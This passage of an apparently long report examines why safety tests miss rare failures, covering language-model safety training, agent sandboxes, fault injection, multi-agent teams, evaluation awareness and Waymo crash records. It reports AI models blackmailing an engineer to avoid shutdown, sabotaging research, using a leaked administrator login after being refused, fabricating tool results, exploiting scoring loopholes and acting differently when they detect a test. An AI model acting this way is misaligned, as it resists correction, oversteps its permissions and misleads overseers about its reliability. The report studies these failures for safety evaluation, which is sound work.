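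Failures early in training can't help with an event that training excludes, because no version of the system has encountered it. Uesato and colleagues drew their test cases from the training distribution, so their results don't cover such events.

### A gap in a language model's safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces one failure to a gap of this kind in training. Anthropic had tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model read a company's emails and learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer.

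The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats, with no examples of agents using tools. They think the model, lacking relevant training, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

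Some of the evidence for this is indirect, because better safety data could reduce blackmail even if something else caused it. A more direct experiment added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to the chat-based training. The tools were never useful for the tasks, but misbehaviour in the agent dilemmas fell slightly faster than with the plain chats, and the difference was statistically significant.

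#### Cases or reasons

The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

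But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

A dataset in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. Three million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also showed the least overall misbehaviour in the separate audit, although its training conversations were much less like the tests.

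The quality of the explanations was crucial. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, in which Anthropic states how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the advice format alone achieved little.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

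### When the test has the same gap

The agent dilemmas exposed the problem in Claude 4 because they differed from its safety training. If Anthropic had also tested the model only in chats, it could have seen good results without knowing how the model behaved as an agent.

When training and tests omit the same events, test results also become less accurate as training improves. Suppose the simulator excludes one in every 1,000 real situations, and the system fails in 30% of the excluded ones. Training in the simulator reduces failures in the other situations but has no effect on the excluded ones. The table shows failures per million runs.

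| Stage of training | Measured in the simulator | In real use | Real rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,200 | 1.002 |
| Middle | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| End | 1 | 301 | 301 |

At the start, the simulator measures the failure rate almost perfectly. By the end, the measured rate has fallen 100,000-fold, but the real rate has fallen only about 330-fold. A developer who validated the simulator on an early version of the system could wrongly trust it for the final one.

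Testing in a separate environment can reveal the gap with far fewer runs. The final system would almost certainly not fail in 10,000 simulator runs, but in 10,000 runs drawn from real use it would meet about ten of the excluded situations and fail in about three of them.

He and colleagues illustrated the same point with a simple classification task. They trained one network on examples that mostly followed a general rule, plus one small region of exceptions. Its training error fell almost to zero, but its accuracy in nine other regions of exceptions was only 45.4%, about as good as guessing. A second network, whose training data covered all ten regions, scored 77.2% on those nine. But its training data included fewer kinds of ordinary examples, and its accuracy on ordinary examples was 70.8%, compared with 92.4% for the first network.

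In driving research, training and test data often lack the same events. *RCG* (2025) notes that developers train and evaluate on large collections of recorded driving, which contain almost no safety-critical events. In its experiments, training against simulated dangerous traffic instead of recorded driving raised driving success by an average of 9.2%.

More sophisticated methods can also leave the same gaps in training and evaluation. He et al. use one criticality model to select training situations, decide when the specialist takes over, and choose situations for the final evaluation. If the model wrongly scores some terrain as safe, the specialist gets little practice on it, the original controller stays in charge there, and the evaluation rarely includes it.

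The researchers reduce this risk with a defensive mixture, which chooses a small share of the terrain at random. But if that share is 1%, terrain the model scored as harmless would appear only a hundredth as often as under plain sampling, so the estimate would usually be too low.

### Can general principles cover unseen events?

An AI system may not need to encounter every kind of disaster in training. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway will still brake for one. If a system learns to slow down when unsure, or to ask before doing something irreversible, those habits could protect it in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

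The advice experiment is good evidence for this view. Training a model to discuss other people's dilemmas changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself, with tools it could use to cause harm. The researchers used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in their initial training data. Language models also have an advantage over robots trained only in a simulator, because their initial training data describes many events that their safety training leaves out. That data can also do harm. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction about hostile AIs contributed to the blackmail.

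Ciosek and Whiteson also found some transfer between rare and normal events. In one version of their car problem, the system couldn't distinguish rare episodes from normal ones, so it had to use one strategy for both. Training on the rare episodes then improved its performance on the normal ones, because the two kinds were fairly similar.

Principles help most when a system can recognise that they apply. In one example from the blackmail test, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, and it went ahead anyway. Better values could prevent that. They would do less for an agent that deletes files after a backup has silently failed, because the agent would need to have learned that backups can fail silently and to check first.

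In the classification task, the researchers deliberately placed the unseen exceptions where the usual rule gave the wrong answer, so learning the rule well didn't help. Real tail events can break the usual rule too. For example, braking is usually the safe response to uncertainty on a road, but not on a railway crossing.

The language-model results also concern failures that were common in the tests. Reducing a failure rate from 22% to 1% is a large improvement, but 1% is still 1,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000. Claude Opus 4.5 later had a failure rate of 0% on the agent dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

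Developers can also build caution into a system directly. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a driving system that estimates the limits of its competence and asks for guidance when it needs help. They report fewer safety violations and better performance in novel situations. Uesato and colleagues' predictor similarly gave higher risk scores to starting poses unlike those in its training data.

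Both approaches work only if the dangerous event looks unfamiliar and ordinary events rarely do. If a robot asks for help in 1% of ordinary episodes and the dangerous event occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the robot will make about 1,000 unnecessary requests for every useful one. Its operators might then raise the threshold for asking so far that the robot did not ask for help when the event occurred.

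## What agent sandboxes include and omit

The people who build a sandbox for a software agent decide what can go wrong in it. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) runs each of its 356 tasks in a container, a sealed package with its own files and programs. The agent has a command line, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a chat tool. It works with copies of a file-sharing site, a code-hosting site and an issue tracker, which run on the testers' own machines. Language models play colleagues and customers, some of whom try to talk the agent into something harmful. Afterward, a script checks the files and websites for damage, and another language model reviews the record of what the agent did.

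### Design choices and the events they remove

Testers start to leave out rare events when they write the tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 of their 356 tasks by hand, had a language model generate the rest by varying the people and the social setting, and checked them all. The tasks therefore cover about 80 basic problems, and any hazard the writers didn't think of is missing from every variation.

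The tools in a sandbox usually work. On a real server, a program may time out, return last week's figures, or report a full disk when the real cause is an expired password. A freshly installed copy of the same program will rarely do any of this unless someone makes it. ToolEmu, an early agent test from 2023, used a language model to emulate tools instead of building them, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). An emulated tool can return a misleading error that nobody programmed. But the errors reflect the model's predictions of how tools behave, so their frequency in the test doesn't show how often they occur in real use.

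Testers also build the files from scratch before each run and delete them afterwards. This removes slow failures, such as a log that fills the disk over 50 tasks, or a mistake in a file on Monday that does no harm until another task needs that file on Friday. It also leaves out the expired credentials, half-finished upgrades and untested backups that accumulate on real servers.

Testers often script simulated colleagues to be deceptive or contradictory, but nobody outside the sandbox receives the agent's messages. If the agent emails the wrong price to 10,000 customers, no customer places an order at that price. An agent without an internet connection also can't overload another company's website or make a payment that the bank refuses to reverse.

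Both broad and narrow permissions can hide failures. If an agent may do anything, a test can't show how it reacts to a refusal, and a read-only agent has no way to delete data by mistake. Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents' permissions and left an administrator's login in one of the database tables. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the login in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. None of the 24 cases came from the task the researchers had designed to tempt the agents, because the agents never found the login in that task's 288 trials.

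Time limits exclude delayed effects from sandbox tests. Kaya and colleagues stopped each trial after 15 turns or ten minutes. They also tested four database systems with a list of scripted mistakes. The list had a category for delayed damage, but they marked its only entry as not applicable to any of the four. They left out scheduled commands that delete data later, although at least one of the systems supports them. Short limits can also create failures. In 17% of the trials that caused damage, the agent ran out of turns before it could report what it had done.

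Scoring can miss harm that occurred. OpenAgentSafety scores runs with both a judge model and a script that checks for damage. In 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the script found damage in a run that the judge had marked safe. The script checks only for damage that someone anticipated, and it ignores unsafe attempts that fail. For o3-mini, the judge marked 73% of runs as unsafe, and the script marked 32%.

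These percentages cover only the runs in which the agent reached the dangerous part of the task. Across the seven models, 35–49% of runs ended earlier, often because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website. Sonnet 4 had the lowest unsafe rate, 49%, but counting its early failures as safe would lower that to about 30%. An earlier test of web agents had revealed the same effect. *LITMUS* (2026) uses the phrase "security through incompetence" for it and notes that the protection weakens as agents improve. The models in OpenAgentSafety date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents probably reach more of the hazards.

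### A clean-up job with a broken backup

Suppose a company wants an agent to free disk space on a database server. The agent lists the largest tables and finds an archive of old orders that no program has read for 60 days. It checks that last night's backup job reported success, then deletes the archive. In the sandbox, this passes because disk usage falls and the company's test orders still go through. The test software then restores the whole database from a saved image for the next run. After 5,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a failure probability below 6 in 10,000.

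On the company's real server, the backup program's password expired in March. Every night since then, the program has written an empty file and reported success. The finance department reads the archive once a quarter. The agent does the same thing it did in the sandbox, and three weeks later the finance department finds that the data are gone.

The test recorded the dangerous behaviour 5,000 times and marked it as correct each time. Testers could therefore find the problem without new runs by searching the old records for deletions the agent made without checking that the backup could be restored. But someone would first have to think of this check, and the search would also flag many harmless deletions.

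Changing the sandbox would show the consequences directly. The costs below are rough judgements for a single database.

| Added condition | What it would reveal | What testers have to build |
|---|---|---|
| The backup file is empty, but its log reports success | Whether the agent looks at the backup itself | A replacement file, which takes minutes |
| Testers try to restore the deleted data after each run | Whether the loss is permanent | A restore procedure for each database system, plus extra time on every run |
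| The backup program's password has expired | Whether the agent follows up small signs of trouble | A login service and a clock that testers can move forward |
| A quarterly job reads the archive | Whether the "unused" table matters | Scheduled jobs, and a way to run three months in a few minutes |
| A colleague in finance knows about the job | Whether the agent asks before deleting | A simulated colleague, and more model calls on every run |

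The easiest change is to make the backup file empty, but the agent would still pass under the original scoring because the test orders don't use the archive. Testers would also have to attempt a restore or run the quarterly job. Tests that add one fault at a time can miss disasters that require two faults together. Five conditions that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, which testers could run 20 times each in 640 runs, but twenty such conditions give more than a million combinations.

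#### A measured version

Kaya and colleagues built a sandbox much like this one. They set up an imaginary shop in nine database systems and ran 9,468 trials with agents based on small open models, most of them with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They marked every 50th record in the production data as protected. A protected record counted as lost only if the database system's own recovery features couldn't restore it.

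With default settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from 15% on MySQL and SQLite to zero in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. Across models, the share ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. The same agent could therefore look harmless or reckless depending on which database system a test uses.

In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything except the tables on a list, which omitted the backup. The shop still worked, so a script that checked only the live tables would have missed 55% of the losses. Whether these deletions count as failures is debatable, since the agent followed its instructions, but without the backup, the next mistake with the orders table could be permanent.

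The sandbox also made some outcomes look worse than they might be on a real server. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can be used to rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the shop's data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. In other ways, the sandbox made recovery easier. On Cassandra, the researchers attempted it seconds after the mistake, while a company might not notice for weeks.

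When Kaya and colleagues used scripts to run 22 standard mistakes on four systems, a working backup, set up as the vendor recommends, restored every protected record. They tested recovery only with this backup or with no prepared backup, so the study doesn't cover a backup that looks healthy but is empty. The live agents worked only without a prepared backup. It's also unclear how far the study's rates apply to the strongest models. Kaya and colleagues cite SABER, a test of coding agents in which every model took harmful actions more than 54% of the time, with little difference between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters.

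### Breaking the tools on purpose

Engineers have long tested equipment by making one part fail and watching the rest, a method called fault injection. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) applies this method to agents. The paper's program runs an agent with its real tools and records every tool reply. It then runs the agent again with one reply altered, for example replaced by a value that is a week out of date. The program replays the recorded replies until the agent makes a different call, then sends the agent's calls to the real tools. Testers can add a safeguard and repeat the run with the same fault to see whether the safeguard works.

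In a test of five agents with 12 types of fault, the best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents seldom crashed. When they failed, they usually accepted a wrong reply and continued confidently, so a company that watched only for error messages would have missed most of the failures.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes loud faults, which produce an error message, from silent ones, such as a truncated result. Agents sometimes made up results even after a loud fault, and a silent fault gives them no error message to consider. The study's software breaks the first call to a chosen tool, then either restores the tool or keeps it broken, depending on the fault. This difference would matter for the clean-up agent. If only the first backup failed, the agent might be able to run another, but with an expired password every backup would fail.

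Telling an agent to reflect on its work may not be enough. ReliabilityBench, cited in the same study, found that an agent designed to review its own mistakes coped worse with combined stresses than a simpler agent did.

Fault injection doesn't show how often faults occur in real use. Suppose an agent mishandles 12.5% of silent faults, the share of AgentCheck scenarios that the best agent failed, and makes 50 tool calls per task. If one call in 10,000 has a silent fault, about 1 task in 1,600 will go wrong. If one call in a million does, about 1 task in 160,000 will.

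An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the injected error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore compares each run with an injected error to a clean run of the same task. It also mentions research that questions how much fault-injection tests can prove.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Most of these sandboxes contain a single agent, but companies increasingly use teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to one agent and to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient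 on average.

No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents missed sepsis cases more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't measure the gap on one task and use it to correct single-agent results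 on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This result is suggestive, but the language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the labels. For the recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

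Naming one agent as safety lead and having the manager write down the safety requirements brought most teams back to roughly the single agent's level. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably do this.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement, it compared separate agents with a single agent that served everyone. In the computing scenarios, separate agents running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

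Some of these failures depend on timing that a single agent never faces. In one set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. In 94–99% of runs, the request was sent to the assistant placing the order, but that assistant received it before ordering in only 47–67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded with no changes, compared with 73% when the order was blocked until the assistant had read its messages.

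A team of separate agents can do better than a single agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But testers could write those instructions only because they had already seen a team fail.

Copies of one model can also fail together because they respond alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. For two of the models, groups did much better when each agent had a different number in its prompt than when all nine had the same number. Both conditions used the same prompts overall, and agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both, so testing one agent at a time would have found almost no difference.

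*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar effect in traffic. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding a road even though it had become the emptier one. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, but no agent did. The study recommends testing whole populations, because individually reasonable responses can produce a bad result together.

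All of these group failures are common enough to appear in small experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times, so a 1-in-1,000 disaster would have only a 3% chance of appearing in each set of runs. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 runs of a single scenario would take 3,000 runs without that failure. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 3,000 runs would use about 138 billion tokens.

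### Emergencies that look staged

An agent that encountered broken backups, expired passwords and panicking colleagues in one afternoon in a sandbox would have good reason to suspect a test. Even a single emergency can look contrived if the server contains only twelve tidy files and one of them holds an administrator's password.

Recent models can change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with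 it.

In most of the staged environments that peralice's group built, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated without such a sentence. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have loopholes, it exploited them. This is only one task, but it suggests that testers may learn more from flaws in ordinary tasks than from environments built to tempt the model.

Developers' own reports also suggest that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as cited in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. A judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect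 of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the audit results.

One remedy is to hide the emergencies among ordinary tasks. If 1 task in 100 contains an emergency, an agent has less reason to expect one. However, collecting 3,000 emergencies then takes 300,000 tasks, which removes much of the efficiency gained by staging them.

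A test modelled on a known accident is also less informative if the developer has trained the model to avoid that accident, which may be the case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test based on a real incident in which agents exceeded their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Days later, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

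### Closed environments and real consequences

Making a sandbox more realistic removes some clues that it is a test, but it gives the agent more ways to do damage. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran copies of websites on their own machines so that an agent couldn't post harmful material on the real ones. Kaya and colleagues gave their agents no command line, because an agent could have used one to get around the permission limits being studied. Their results therefore exclude any accident that begins on the command line, where many real agents do most of their work.

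*LITMUS* makes testing more realistic by letting agents work in a real operating system, which it rolls back after each run. It criticises another test that uses a real operating system without rollback, because testers can't reliably repeat the runs. Rollback can restore deleted files and altered settings, but it can't recall an email, cancel a bank transfer or make someone forget a password that the agent has published. To include those consequences, testers have to simulate them or accept some risk to outsiders. Paliskara and colleagues cite a case of such harm, in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki.

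As an inexpensive compromise, the company can restore last night's backup onto a spare machine with no outside connections and have the clean-up agent work there. The agent sees the real tables, with their clutter, and can't harm the live database. If the backup is empty, the engineers will find out before the test begins. They would still need to protect the customer records in the copy and run the quarterly finance job on it after the agent finishes.

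## What the records of deployed vehicle fleets show

A company that already runs driverless cars on public roads can estimate their risk by counting crashes. It doesn't have to guess how often pedestrians step into the road or what happens after a collision, because the cars encounter situations at their real frequency and with their real consequences. But the fleet's record samples only the part of the deployment distribution that the fleet has reached. If the cars have never driven in snow, the company can learn no more about snow from their record than from a simulator without snow.

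Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's results are a bad guide to the rest of the industry because companies with poor records have less reason to publish their mileage.

### The comparison at 56.7 million miles

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, road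 types and vehicle types.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those causing injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87–99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76–98%).

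The study found no statistically significant increase in any of its 11 crash types, but for the rarer types it may have had too little data to detect one. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles. That was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

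The comparison also depends on how researchers adjust the human figures. American drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury rate to compensate. They didn't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, they also weighted the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They couldn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison understates their advantage.

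### The record at 271 million miles

Waymo uses the same methods on its safety data page, which it updates as new crash reports come in. Through March 2026, the page covered 220.6 million driverless miles and showed 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The latest update, through June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It shows 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

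| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
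| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The injury result doesn't depend on the correction for unreported human crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The serious-injury result is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three crashes, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 85% to 99%. Waymo also classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three more serious crashes among those cases would double Waymo's rate but leave it about 90% below the human rate.

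Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes that deploy them have also fallen by 82%. But the size of the reduction also depends on whether empty miles are counted. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If that held for the whole fleet, Waymo would have about 64% fewer injury crashes per mile with a passenger than human drivers have per mile of any kind.

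### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers conducted the 56.7-million-mile study, and the company supplies the mileage. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and NHTSA can investigate if a company's crash reports look inconsistent, but neither safeguard directly tests the mileage. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to make a crash rate equal to human drivers' look like an 82% reduction.

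The most independent check is a study by Teoh and colleagues, supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and had 81% fewer injury crashes. These rates still depend on Waymo's mileage figures.

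The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, whereas Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'.

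*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of the total shrinks. The paper's results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's, but this method can't show whether the total has fallen.

### How many fatal crashes to expect

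Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues' data make it possible to calculate how many to expect. In the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. The expected number over Waymo's distance is:

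4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million ≈ 6

This figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including those whose drivers did nothing wrong, so it is the right comparison for a fleet whose crashes count regardless of fault. Multiplying Waymo's distance by the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would give only about three deaths, partly because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. The estimate of six may still be too high for the streets Waymo uses, because at least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, while none of Waymo's 64 did.

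With six expected, the number of fatal crashes on record would support very different conclusions.

| Fatal crashes on record | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% upper bound, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 105% |
| 3 | 15% | 129% |

Even a record with no fatal crashes would show only that the cars' fatal crash rate is less than half that of human drivers. If there were two, the record could not rule out a rate equal to the human one. Even if the cars' true rate were 80% lower than the human one, there would be a one-in-three chance of two or more fatal crashes.

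Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through December 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the 50 million miles Waymo had driven by then. Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, a figure that applies only if nobody has died. At its recent pace, the fleet would have passed that mark in early July 2026.

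Deaths may not have fallen by the same 82% as injuries, because fatal crashes involve a different mix of situations. Waymo's page lists nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant. Waymo points out that its cars are designed not to speed or drive drunk or distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't show how often the software itself makes fatal mistakes.

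### Harms without a collision

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for four minutes could contribute to the patient's death without hitting anything. Hospital records would include the death, but crash statistics would count the robotaxi's drive as miles without a crash. Crash statistics also leave out the disruption when a dozen cars stop at once and close a street, unless someone hits one of them.

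Fleet records can leave out collisions that a robotaxi helps to cause. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts a crash only if the Waymo car hits something or is hit. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and a driver swerves around it into a third vehicle, the comparison excludes the crash. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the definition is consistent. But if robotaxis stop unexpectedly more often than people do, the comparison leaves out more harm from robotaxis than from human drivers. A city would need separate counts of stalled robotaxis, blocked emergency vehicles and nearby crashes to measure that harm.

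### When the whole fleet fails together

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent events. This is a reasonable approximation for human drivers, since one person falling asleep doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. But Waymo's cars share software, so one bad update could put the same fault in all of them.

The intervals could be badly misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1 software release in 100 contains a fault that causes 50 serious crashes before engineers withdraw it, and a fleet has had 40 releases. There is a 67% chance that none of them was faulty. The record might then show three serious crashes, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 9. But faulty releases would add 20 crashes on average (40 × 1% × 50), so the true expected number would be 23, which is far outside the interval, though still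 well below the 58 expected from human drivers.

For serious faults introduced by a software release, the sample size is the number of releases, not miles. By the rule of three, 40 releases without such a fault are compatible with up to about a 7% chance of one in the next release. Waymo pools the results of all its past software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Its record therefore can't show whether the newest version is as safe as the earlier ones were on average.

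A shared failure can also start outside the software. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in unusual situations. If a power cut darkened every traffic light in a city, hundreds of cars might request help at once and wait in the street for a response. There might be enough workers for ordinary days but too few for this, and the fleet's record might not reveal the shortage because it covers almost no other kind of day.

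Driving more miles in the same cities does little to fill this gap. Across its five areas, Waymo has fewer than 20 city-years of driverless service. There is about a two-in-three chance that a record of that length would not include a disaster that strikes each city once in 50 years. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles driven in a year but not the chance of an earthquake that year.

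### Reconstructions of past fatal crashes

Since fatal crashes are so rare, Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, the software drove one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the chain of events, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond.

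Road data show a similar pattern. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. In both kinds of evidence, the software is better at avoiding crashes it would cause than crashes caused by another driver's mistake.

If the software avoids between 82% and 100% of the six fatal crashes expected from human drivers, as the reconstructions suggest, about one or none should remain. Four or more recorded fatal crashes would be strong evidence that the reconstructions were too optimistic or that the software causes fatal crashes that human drivers would not have had.

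The reconstructions can't show new crashes that the software might cause, because every case began with a human driver. If a drunk driver ran a red light, replacing that driver with software that stops at red lights removes the crash almost by definition. The road record includes software mistakes, but probably not one that kills someone only once in a billion miles.

Snow is missing from both, since Chandler and Waymo's current cities get little or none. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven only a limited distance. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* provides human freeway crash rates for a future comparison and finds that they differ greatly between cities. Waymo will need a separate record for freeways, where higher speeds make a software mistake more likely to kill someone.

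## Incidents that the tests did not contain

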